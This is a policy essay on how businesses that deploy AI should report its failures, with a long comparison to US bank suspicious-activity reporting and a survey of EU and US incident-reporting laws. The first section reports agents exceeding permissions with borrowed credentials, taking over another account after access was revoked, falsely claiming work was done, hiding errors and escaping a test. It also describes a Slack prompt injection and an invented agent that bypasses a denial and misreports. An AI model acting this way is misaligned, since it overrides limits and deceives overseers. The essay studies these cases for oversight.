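# How companies that use AI should report its failures: lessons from bank reporting of suspicious activity

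## Deployers, incidents and the two ways reporting fails

AI incident reporting means passing information about AI failures to people who can act on it or learn from it. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so, and a near miss is an incident that caused no harm. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have long-established reporting systems. Those for AI are new and patchy, and most of the existing rules apply to the few companies that build the most powerful models, although many failures come to light in the businesses that use those models.

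### Who sees a failure

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system (EU law calls it the "provider"). The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to customers, whether or not it built the model. An airline with a chatbot is a deployer, as is a manufacturer that uses AI to order parts. The user is the person who gives the system its instructions, often an employee or customer of the deployer. The regulator is the public authority that enforces the rules and may receive reports.

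Much of the recent concern is about agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or placing orders. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, put the number of agent tools in circulation by early 2026 in the hundreds of thousands, many of them meant for finance and business operations.

Developers test their models before release, but a test covers only what the testers thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists unexpected behaviour, attacks and unforeseen uses as problems that appear only once a system is in use. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. For *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) at OpenAI had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Conversations with these signs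 were roughly twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. In one, the assistant promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, and the user waited hours for work the assistant could not do.

A deployer also has context that the developer lacks, such as which permissions it withheld from an agent and what the agent was supposed to be doing. But it still has incomplete information, because signs of one failure may be spread across a cloud provider, a partner company and a customer. Its automated monitoring will also miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

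A developer that runs its own model internally is also a deployer. In July 2026 OpenAI paused internal use of a model that had worked around its restrictions, and built new safeguards before resuming (Zvi Mowshowitz discussed the episode in a newsletter on AI). Because the use was internal, no outside customer was there to notice the problem. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends that reporting duties cover training, testing and internal use, because several of the year's most serious incidents happened before any customer had the model.

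### Four kinds of event

In a malfunction, the system breaks down or gets something wrong. *Owner-Harm* (2026) records a case in which Air Canada's chatbot offered a customer refund terms that the airline had not authorised, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline to them in February 2024.

Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives the example of an AI-assisted financial scam that took $25.6 million.

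In an attack from outside, a third party turns the system against the people it works for, often through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page, message or calendar entry that the system will read. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor described how a planted instruction could make the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace chat service, hand over access tokens from private channels. *Owner-Harm* also lists this case.

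In an alignment failure, the system pursues something that its developer and user did not want, although nothing has broken and nobody is misusing it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a personal agent that, while handling a booking for its user, discovered that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tested this weakness by cancelling the reservation of the stranger at the front of the queue, which moved its user from fourth place to third.

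These categories are less distinct than the examples suggest. *Owner-Harm* classifies the Air Canada case as an agent exceeding its authority, though many people would call it an ordinary error. Sheahan counts as misalignment a case in which ChatGPT answered an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows of the user's data, but many IT departments would log it as a bug. The classification matters because it affects who needs to be told. The firm's security team needs to know about a stolen token, and the police may need to know about a fraudster. The developer needs to know about an alignment failure, because the same failure could occur at any other deployer of the model and only the developer can change the model.

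### Whether harm must have occurred

Definitions of "incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves the word for events that actually harmed health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines a "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes any alleged "harm or near harm event". Wei and Heim also include near misses, but they use "hazard" to mean a flaw in the system that has not yet met the conditions in which it could do damage. People can therefore agree on the facts of a case and still disagree about whether it was an incident, a hazard or neither. The legal definitions are narrower and mostly require serious harm.

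Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count the same failure, repeated across many deployments of one model, as one incident or many.

### The purchasing agent

An invented case illustrates the choices. A manufacturer uses an AI agent, built on another company's model, to buy supplies. The agent tries to place an order, but the purchasing system denies it permission. It then finds an employee's stored login, uses it to place the order, and reports that everything went normally. The goods arrive at the right price, and nobody loses money.

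Each step resembles a real case in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), which collected cases from posts on the social network X. One coding agent, assigned to set up a demonstration account, used stored credentials to write a paid subscription directly into the live database. Another agent, whose operator had revoked its access to a chat service, took over a different agent's account and kept posting. A third told its user twice that it had saved files to disk when it had not, and the data was lost. The evidence is mostly screenshots, so any single case could be exaggerated or fake, but the pattern recurs across products from several developers.

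The borrowed login also hides who placed the order. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) identifies missing attribution as a common weakness of agent systems, meaning that the service an agent uses cannot tell the agent's actions from those of the person whose credentials it holds. The paper cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside tools, of which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. The manufacturer's records therefore attribute the order to a colleague, while the agent reported that nothing unusual happened. Both records are false, but a manager who compares them may find no reason to ask questions.

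This is a near miss in Wei and Heim's terms and probably a hazard at most in the OECD's. It looks like an alignment failure, but a planted instruction or a badly configured permission could have left much the same traces.

### Where a report could go

Suppose the colleague notices an order she did not place. The easiest step is to tell the firm's managers, who may well change the password, restrict the agent's access and carry on without reporting it further. The firm's lawyers may prefer that the report stop there. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a company that keeps a written record of harm from AI may be creating documents its opponents can use in a future lawsuit. Many companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

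The firm could tell the developer, which is in the best position to find out whether the model does this elsewhere. The developer might even notice first. OpenAI monitors some of its customers' agents for signs of misalignment, but its *Misalignment monitoring* guide warns that a flag means only that an action needs review, and that the system can miss problems or flag legitimate activity. Monitoring might show that an agent picked up a login, for example, but not whether the firm allowed it. The developer then largely decides what to disclose publicly. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, is a voluntary scheme for disclosing cases at OpenAI itself. The six reports released with it include cases of agents inventing data, putting files on the public internet without permission, and hiding errors from the people in charge of them. All six arose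 while the systems were still in development, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

It is hard for companies that use AI to report its failures to a regulator. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report even agents that break out of a test and attack other organisations. State laws are aimed at frontier developers. In October 2026 a White House task force put an official in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the federal government, but Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes it as a process for AI labs. Even large developers have handled such reports badly. When OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance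 scheme, it waited a month and then wrote to a general public inbox. A manufacturer with one odd purchase order to report has even less idea where to write.

A shared industry body could take reports in confidence and pool them. American aviation works partly like this. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary programmes at the Federal Aviation Administration, each for a different group such as pilots, dispatchers or technicians. For AI, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a common framework with mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and suggests professional associations among the bodies that could receive reports. Little of this exists yet. McGregor, who began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, expected companies and governments to build their own collections and share them, but he says this has not happened in the way he hoped.

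That leaves the public databases. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, but Booth (2026) describes it in TIME as, in practice, a crowd-sourced store of media reports. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The OECD's automated monitor receives about 1,000 AI-related events from a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated news, which leaves around ten a day. The OECD does not independently verify the stories.

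Neither database is likely to include the purchasing agent's incident, because no journalist would write about it. For this reason, Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for incidents on X. They found 698 separate cases between October 2025 and March 2026, with 65 in the first month and 319 in the last. However, 516 of them got the lowest qualifying score, and some of the rise may reflect greater attention. The OECD's monitor logged a news story about the study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). The research centre behind the study now keeps a continuing count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which had passed 1,600 cases for 2026 when Eastern Eye (2026) reported on it. Most came from software developers. This method finds an incident only if someone notices it, sees that it matters and posts about it, and purchasing departments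 seldom post about their near misses on X.

### Silence and flood

Reporting can fail because information about real failures never reaches anyone who could use it. The purchasing agent's failure will most likely go unreported, as far larger ones have. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a security test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in from Hugging Face, Wheatley reported. Other developers then looked for similar incidents and found some that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to Matias and Zhang. Google knew that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, but didn't say so publicly until nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, Fischer and Presta write. Companies that don't know about a failure need a different remedy from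 those reluctant to disclose one, because a duty to report doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the failure.

Reporting can also fail when important reports arrive but are lost among reports nobody needs. The X study gives a rough idea of the proportions. Of 183,420 posts that passed a first filter for signs of misbehaviour, a language model found clear evidence of it in 895, or about one in 205. An agency whose staff read every form would need some other way to find the important ones. The purchasing agent's form would not stand out, because it would record that the agent used the wrong login, the order was correct and the password was changed.

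The remedies for under-reporting and over-reporting conflict. Penalizing firms for silence gives them a reason to report anything that might later look bad, while a threshold high enough to limit the number of reports would also exclude the case of the purchasing agent. Banks have faced this conflict for decades, because anti-money-laundering law requires them to report mere suspicion, often about events only they can see, and punishes them if they don't. They have sent governments millions of reports, many of little use, so their experience is the fullest available record of how measures against under-reporting can lead to over-reporting.

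## What happened when banks had to report suspicion

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has extended several times, requires US banks to file two main kinds of report. Banks file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when somebody judges that a transaction may involve crime, and a currency transaction report (CTR) based only on the amount of cash. Both go to FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that stores them and makes them available to investigators.

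### How a suspicious activity report comes about

Suppose the owner of a small restaurant deposits $9,400 in cash on Monday, $9,600 on Wednesday and $9,500 on Friday. A bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR) when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, and each of her deposits is below that. She may be depositing the takings from a good week, or she may be splitting up a larger sum to avoid the report, which is a crime called structuring.

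The process usually starts with an alert. Large banks run software that compares transactions with known patterns and with the customer's past behaviour, and most such systems can detect possible structuring. A cashier who finds a customer's conduct odd can also refer the case. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2009), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the next steps. An analyst researches the alert, which here would mean checking whether such deposits are normal for the restaurant. The bank's compliance officer then decides whether to file a report.

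The legal test depends on both the amount of money involved and the bank's judgement. In general, a bank must report a suspected violation of law involving $5,000 or more if it can identify a suspect, and $25,000 or more if it cannot. The threshold for suspected money laundering is $5,000, and there is no minimum for suspected abuse by the bank's own staff. A transaction at or above the threshold can qualify if it has no apparent lawful purpose, or if it is unusual for the customer and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. Two competent analysts could disagree about whether the same transaction qualifies, and the bank examiners' manual describes the decision as subjective.

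If the bank files a report, it must write an account of what happened and why it looks suspicious. FinCEN told filers in 2007 that most inadequate accounts just repeated information from other boxes on the form and didn't explain why the transaction was unusual for that customer. The bank has 30 days to file after first detecting the activity, or 60 if it has no suspect, and in urgent cases it must also contact law enforcement directly. It keeps the supporting documents for five years. The bank must not tell the customer about the report, and often hears nothing more about it from the government.

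The report then goes into a database. Each month, regional teams of investigators review some of the new reports from their area. Otherwise, a report is read only when someone searches for a name or account in it, perhaps years later. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to the search tool, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

### Reports that a fixed sum triggers

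A CTR doesn't require suspicion. If the restaurant owner had deposited the whole $28,500 on Friday, the bank would have verified her identity, recorded whose money it was and filed the form. But a bank must add together related transactions made on the same day, and some banks told the GAO that they found the instructions for doing so unclear.

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. As a result, a rule that once covered exceptional amounts of cash now covers much more ordinary ones, although nobody decided that it should. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) calculates that the equivalent sum in 2023 was about $72,880. With an inflation-adjusted threshold, banks and other institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer CTRs each year since 2014.

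A fixed threshold is easy to apply and check, but a customer who knows the figure can stay under it. Banks therefore have to watch for people avoiding CTRs in this way, which is called structuring, and file SARs about them. This adds a lot of work under the SAR rule, which requires judgement. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large US banks about their work in 2017, found that 18% of alerts concerned structuring at the banks that counted alerts by type.

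### From 163,000 reports to 4.8 million

The SAR dates from 1996, when it replaced older forms for referring suspected crimes to the authorities. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress and FinCEN extended the duty to file SARs to securities firms, insurers, casinos and money services businesses such as money transmitters.

| Year | SARs from banks and other deposit-taking institutions | SARs from all institutions |
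|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 162,720 | 163,184 |
| 2001 | 203,528 | 204,905 |
| 2002 | 273,823 | 281,373 |
| 2003 | 288,343 | 507,217 |
| 2004 | 381,671 | 689,414 |
| 2005 | 522,655 | 919,230 |
| 2006 | 567,080 | 1,078,894 |
| 2007 | 649,176 | 1,250,439 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 2.6 million | 4.7 million |

The figures up to 2007 come from the GAO's 2009 study, and those for fiscal 2024 come from ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). In fiscal 2025 the total rose again, to 4.8 million SARs, or about 13,000 a day, alongside 21.5 million CTRs. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), from the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower total of 4.1 million for 2025 but also shows a rise from the year before.

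New kinds of filer explain part of the growth in the overall total, but reports from deposit-taking institutions also quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and quadrupled again by fiscal 2024. Because the dollar thresholds for these institutions' SARs have not changed since the 1990s, inflation has brought smaller transactions under the rule, but it cannot account for a sixteenfold rise.

The bankers, regulators and investigators the GAO interviewed for its 2009 study most often attributed the increase in reports up to 2007 to a series of well-publicised penalties and to monitoring software, which identified far more unusual activity than staff could find by hand. They also mentioned greater awareness after 2001, better training and clearer guidance for examinations.

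Software makes the problem larger because it can raise alerts continuously, but a person still has to review each one. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. Companies that use software to monitor their AI agents could face a similar workload. Filing was also concentrated in a few firms. In 2007 the 31 largest banks made up less than half a percent of the deposit-taking institutions that filed, but sent 44% of those institutions' reports.

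### Penalties and defensive filing

In 2004 FinCEN and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Riggs Bank $25 million for wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act. The following year Riggs pleaded guilty to crimes involving repeated failures over SARs. Also in 2004, AmSouth Bank agreed to forfeit $40 million over SAR failures in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back charges while a company meets certain conditions. FinCEN and the Federal Reserve fined AmSouth another $10 million.

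Many of the bankers who spoke to the GAO said that these cases, especially AmSouth's, had made the industry fear routine prosecution for failing to file reports. Justice Department officials said this fear was misplaced. They said that their criminal investigations had generally not been about a few missed reports, and that a bank with an otherwise effective programme would not generally face charges over an isolated lapse.

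Most of the bankers also said that defensive filing, or reporting to avoid blame for silence, had added to the numbers. They were thinking mainly of the examinations at which regulators review a bank's compliance. A needless report takes some staff time, but an examiner may ask about a report that the bank did not file. Yet under the examiners' manual, first issued in 2005, examiners were to judge the bank's decision-making process. They were generally not to criticise a bank that had followed its process and decided not to file, unless the failure to file was significant or showed bad faith.

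The regulators doubted that much defensive filing took place. Three of them called the evidence anecdotal, while FinCEN and the Comptroller's office said they had each analysed the practice and found little sign of it. Regulators and bankers disagreed partly about what the term meant. FinCEN did not count a report as defensive if a bank was unsure and filed a complete and accurate form as a precaution. Many bankers would have called that a defensive filing. Under either definition, the practice would also be hard to detect from the forms, because a bank does not write on the form that it filed out of fear.

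In the interviews, bankers at most of the institutions that filed relatively few SARs said they sometimes filed defensively, while some at institutions that filed many said they generally did not. The heavy filers sent most of the reports, so if they were being candid, defensive filing would explain only a modest part of the growth. They also had the most sophisticated software, so they may have had less need to file on a hunch.

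The yearly figures are consistent with penalties having increased filings, but do not prove that they did. SARs from deposit-taking institutions rose by 32% in 2004 and 37% in 2005, the years of the Riggs and AmSouth cases, and then by only 9% in 2006. The very largest banks had their biggest increase in 2005. But filings had also risen by 35% in 2002, before either case. The GAO concluded that it could not determine how much each cause had contributed. Economists have modelled how penalties could produce over-reporting, but we cannot measure how much occurred from these interviews and totals.

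FinCEN has continued to impose large penalties, including more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025 across three cases, one of them against TD Bank. In August 2026 it fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, a record for a broker-dealer, according to *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a review by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### What compliance costs

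The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act and related rules. These figures cover much more than SARs, including checks on customers' identities. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks and estimated that their direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million each. Reporting accounted for 28% of these costs on average. Compliance took a larger share of operating expenses at the smallest banks, about 2% at each of the bottom three compared with less than 1% at each of the three largest. Eleven banks are too few to generalize to the industry, but GAO, unlike the Bank Policy Institute, does not represent banks' interests.

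Politicians often use larger numbers. A June letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) puts the annual cost of compliance at $59 billion. The figure comes from a study by the consultancy Forrester for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools.

### How much investigators use the reports

The best-known figure on the usefulness of SARs is 4%. It comes from the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks and has argued for lighter reporting rules. Some of the 19 banks it surveyed tracked inquiries from law enforcement, and at the median bank among these, 4% of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry. For CTRs, the average was 0.44%. If the 4% held for all 19 banks, they would have received inquiries about some 26,000 reports, or one for every 625 alerts their staff reviewed.

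A follow-up inquiry means that an investigator came back to the bank. But an investigator can also read a SAR in the database, learn of an account or an associate, and never call the bank, which cannot see how its reports are used there. The institute's survey, carried out in 2018 on reports from 2017, may also have been too early to capture some uses, since law enforcement officials have told Congress that a report can become useful months or years after filing. Analysts also use reports in bulk, and can do so without contacting the banks that filed them. In September 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of online investment scams that drew on 33,904 reports and identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity.

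For these reasons, 4% is better read as a minimum than as the share of SARs that proved useful. Even that minimum comes from a few large banks that happened to keep records, but the House letter applies it to all 4.8 million SARs filed in 2025. Still, a bank cannot show that a report was useful just by saying that someone may need it one day, since that is true of every report.

The GAO's 2024 study of CTRs, which Congress asked for in a 2020 law, avoids some of these difficulties. It used records of which reports law enforcement had opened. Between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's own portal to access about 5.4% of the CTRs filed in that period. The ten-year window gave many of the older reports time to become useful. But the figure leaves out access through the systems of nine federal agencies that also download the data, which FinCEN does not track. Those systems handled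 61.4 million of the 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. When the GAO added access logs from agencies' internal systems for 2023, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the decade's CTRs in that year.

So most CTRs probably do go unread, but that doesn't mean most SARs do. A CTR records that someone handled cash, which is usually innocent, whereas a SAR gives a bank's reasons for suspicion and names people an investigator may already be looking for.

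Investigating agencies report much more favourable figures. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, 88.6% of cases opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one bank report linked to the main subject. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to SARs or CTRs ranged from 15.1% in international terrorism to 47.6% in organised drug crime, and was 38.8% in complex financial crime. The agencies supplied these figures, and FinCEN published them in its annual review. The agencies and FinCEN all have an interest in continuing to receive the reports.

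The banks' figures measure the share of reports that led to an inquiry, while the agencies' percentages measure the share of investigations that involved a report. Both can be true because a small number of reports can matter to many investigations. Across the five FBI programmes in FinCEN's review, about 20,000 SARs named the subjects of investigations in fiscal 2025. That was enough to reach a large share of the FBI's cases, yet it was equal to less than half of one percent of the SARs filed that year. The true share is higher because other agencies also use the database.

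A link between a report and a case may also mean very little. In two-thirds of the IRS's new cases, the main subject had a CTR on file, but so will many people who run a cash business, whether or not they cheat on their taxes. The IRS (2026) announced that its investigators had searched the data in 94% of cases, but that doesn't show that they found anything useful. The share of cases that began with a bank report is better evidence. It was 11.7% of the cases opened in fiscal 2025, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a SAR. In those cases the report alerted investigators to something they would otherwise have had to discover themselves, as it was designed to do.

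When FinCEN surveyed users of its search tool, 91% of about 1,400 respondents found the data valuable, though FinCEN warns that the response rate was low. The GAO's 2020 study is stronger because it surveyed a representative sample of staff at six federal agencies. More than 72% had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018, most often to identify new subjects or expand an existing case. Both surveys show that investigators want the database, but not how many of its reports they could do without.

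### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal banking regulators published answers to frequently asked questions about SARs. They explained that a bank does not have to file a SAR just because a customer's cash deposits come close to $10,000, unless it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the CTR rule. The restaurant owner's three deposits would therefore not require a report on their own. A bank that has filed a SAR does not have to separately review the customer to see whether the activity has continued. It also does not have to document a decision not to file, although the examiners' manual had long encouraged banks to do so.

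This last point makes it easier not to file, which should reduce defensive filing. But a bank that keeps no record of its reasons has less to show an examiner who later questions the decision, so a cautious compliance officer may keep writing them down. The answers only clarified existing law. The House letter asked FinCEN to write them into a regulation, which would give banks more to rely on.

On April 10, 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed a wider change to the anti-money-laundering programmes of controls, training and audits that financial institutions must maintain. Institutions would direct more of their effort to higher-risk customers and activities. Once a bank had properly established its programme, regulators could take certain enforcement or supervisory actions only for the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. FinCEN describes this as a move from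 technical compliance to effectiveness. Other banking regulators issued their own proposals in April, and the Federal Reserve issued a matching one in July.

The proposal addresses the fear behind defensive filing, but banks have had similar assurances before. In 2005, the examiners' manual already discouraged criticism of individual decisions, and prosecutors told the GAO that they did not pursue isolated lapses, yet the number of SARs kept rising. A binding rule would carry more weight than a manual, and the duty to consult FinCEN might restrain an overzealous examiner. But a bank would still have to trust that, after a scandal, regulators would not call a run of missed reports a serious failure.

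The proposed rule would not change the dollar thresholds. French Hill, chairman of the House committee, and Warren Davidson, chairman of its subcommittee on illicit finance, wrote in the June letter that they were "deeply disappointed" by this. They blamed the old thresholds for tens of millions of unused reports. Their committee had already advanced a bill, H.R. 1799, to raise the thresholds and link them to inflation.

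Raising the reporting thresholds would reduce CTRs much more than SARs. According to a FinCEN estimate in the GAO's 2020 study, doubling both thresholds would have cut banks' 2018 CTRs by 65% but their SARs by only 21%, evidently because most SARs concern sums well above the minimum. Law enforcement agencies told the GAO that they would lose useful intelligence, while some industry associations welcomed the savings. The estimate doesn't show how many of the lost reports would have been useful to investigators.

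Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the Treasury was considering raising the thresholds and might also take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). But FinCEN has lowered a threshold where it sees a particular danger. In parts of Texas and New Mexico near the Mexican border, money services businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. FinCEN renewed this requirement in September 2026 but narrowed it from whole counties to specific zip codes.

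The April rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, when Morrison Foerster published its review. FinCEN had not announced a target date for the final version, according to the accounting firm BDO, and institutions would have about 12 months to comply once it appeared. Evidence on whether the rule reduces defensive filing is therefore unlikely before 2028.

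## The view that only serious harm should be reportable

Lawmakers could avoid a flood of reports like the one banks produce by making very few events reportable. The law would list a few serious outcomes, such as deaths and failures of critical infrastructure, and leave companies to decide what to do about everything else. Most AI reporting laws take roughly this form.

### The case for a short list

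Banks have to judge whether a deposit is suspicious. A death or a power cut is much easier to recognise, even if it takes time to establish that an AI system caused it. A company that knows it has had no such event can be confident that it has nothing to report, so it has little reason to file defensively.

A short list of reportable events keeps the number of reports low because the events on it are rare. A clear rule would not be enough by itself. The rule for currency transaction reports is very clear, but banks still file millions of them because large cash transactions are common. Even the AI Incident Database, which also accepts events that nearly caused harm, grew by only about one incident a day in 2025. One official could read that many reports in full and telephone the companies with questions.

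When reports are few, the law can also require the agency to act on them. Under the EU AI Act, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident. No agency could do that for thousands of reports a day.

The short list also means that small companies would not need a compliance department. Compliance takes up a larger share of expenses at the smallest banks than at larger ones, and many businesses that use AI are much smaller than a bank. If the manufacturer with the purchasing agent had to report suspicious behaviour, it would need to monitor the agent, pay someone to review the alerts, and probably record why it did not report most of them. With a short list, it would only need to know what is on the list and whom to call.

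### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argues for narrow definitions in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), starting from the claim that people confuse three different activities. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a public authority, usually required by law, after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, done mainly by the developer's own staff.

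Suppose a developer discovers a new way to trick its model into ignoring its safeguards. The developer would share the trick with other developers. If somebody then used it in an attack that killed people, the developer would report the attack to the government, and the response would include cutting off the attacker's access.

The Forum worries that a reporting law could damage the other two. If a conversation with a competitor about a near miss could trigger a duty to report, companies would share less. Collecting reports also doesn't make anyone safer if the government doesn't hire people to act on them. Broad definitions make the important reports harder to find, and vague ones lead companies to report different things, which makes the results impossible to compare. The Forum therefore wants definitions tied to "concrete thresholds or harm categories", and considers voluntary sharing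 generally better for near misses and other early warnings.

The Forum's members have had a voluntary agreement for such sharing since March 2025. It covers flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member companies, but the brief gives no figures or examples that would let an outsider judge how much the members shared.

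The Forum's members would benefit from narrow definitions, and the Forum also wants the companies that must report to help write them. Still, the history of SARs supports its point about volume. The proposal is weaker on near misses at companies outside the Forum. The Forum hopes to bring in more frontier developers and perhaps government partners, but the manufacturer could not join. Other developers would learn of the manufacturer's odd purchase order only if the manufacturer told the model's developer and that developer chose to pass it on.

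### The laws at a glance

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer; deployers must alert the developer and the authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Expected from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developer | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Applies since January 2026 |
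| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Applies from January 2027 |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Frontier developer | 72 hours | Bill |

### Serious incidents in EU law

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- somebody dies or suffers serious damage to their health
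- critical infrastructure suffers a severe disruption that cannot be undone
- somebody breaches EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- property or the environment suffers serious harm

The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that results from a human decision, as when a doctor gives the wrong treatment because an AI system misread a scan. The item on fundamental rights fits least well in a short, clear list. A hiring system may wrongly screen out older applicants for years before anyone notices, and lawyers may then argue about whether it broke discrimination law.

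Article 73 places the main duty to report on the developer of a high-risk system. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, education and access to essential services, and some AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The developer must report to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products, in the country where the incident happened. It must do so as soon as it has established that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

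These periods can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that is slow to tell the developer may leave it less time to report. A developer that does not yet have all the facts may file an incomplete report and finish it later, which partly addresses the Forum's concern that short deadlines produce unreliable reports. The developer must then investigate and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

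If another EU law already requires equivalent reports, or the system is a medical device, the AI Act requires a separate report only for breaches of fundamental rights. Companies report the other harms through their industry's existing channels.

Article 26(5) requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the deployer cannot reach the developer, it must follow Article 73 itself. Even if no harm has occurred, a deployer must tell the developer and the authority, and stop using the system, if it has reason to think that using the system according to its instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

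Few other AI laws require this much of an ordinary business, but the duty covers only high-risk systems. An agent that orders supplies for a factory would not normally count as high-risk, so the manufacturer would not have to report anything under Article 26(5) even if its agent used a borrowed login again and this led to a large loss.

### What the EU has postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a week earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, came into force and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 26 is among the postponed provisions, so deployers do not yet have to report anything under it.

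The starting date of Article 73 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter of the Act, and the Omnibus does not postpone it by name. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an online copy of the provision, still gives August 2026. But the later dates are the more sensible reading, because the duty concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until then. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives those dates, December 2027 and August 2028, for incident reporting too.

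Many systems will remain outside the rules even then. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a single unit lawfully sold before the date exempts later units of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

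The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, which must pass the information to a national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this among several changes that centralise enforcement. The AI Office will also be able to fine these companies for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them, which would include the duty to report.

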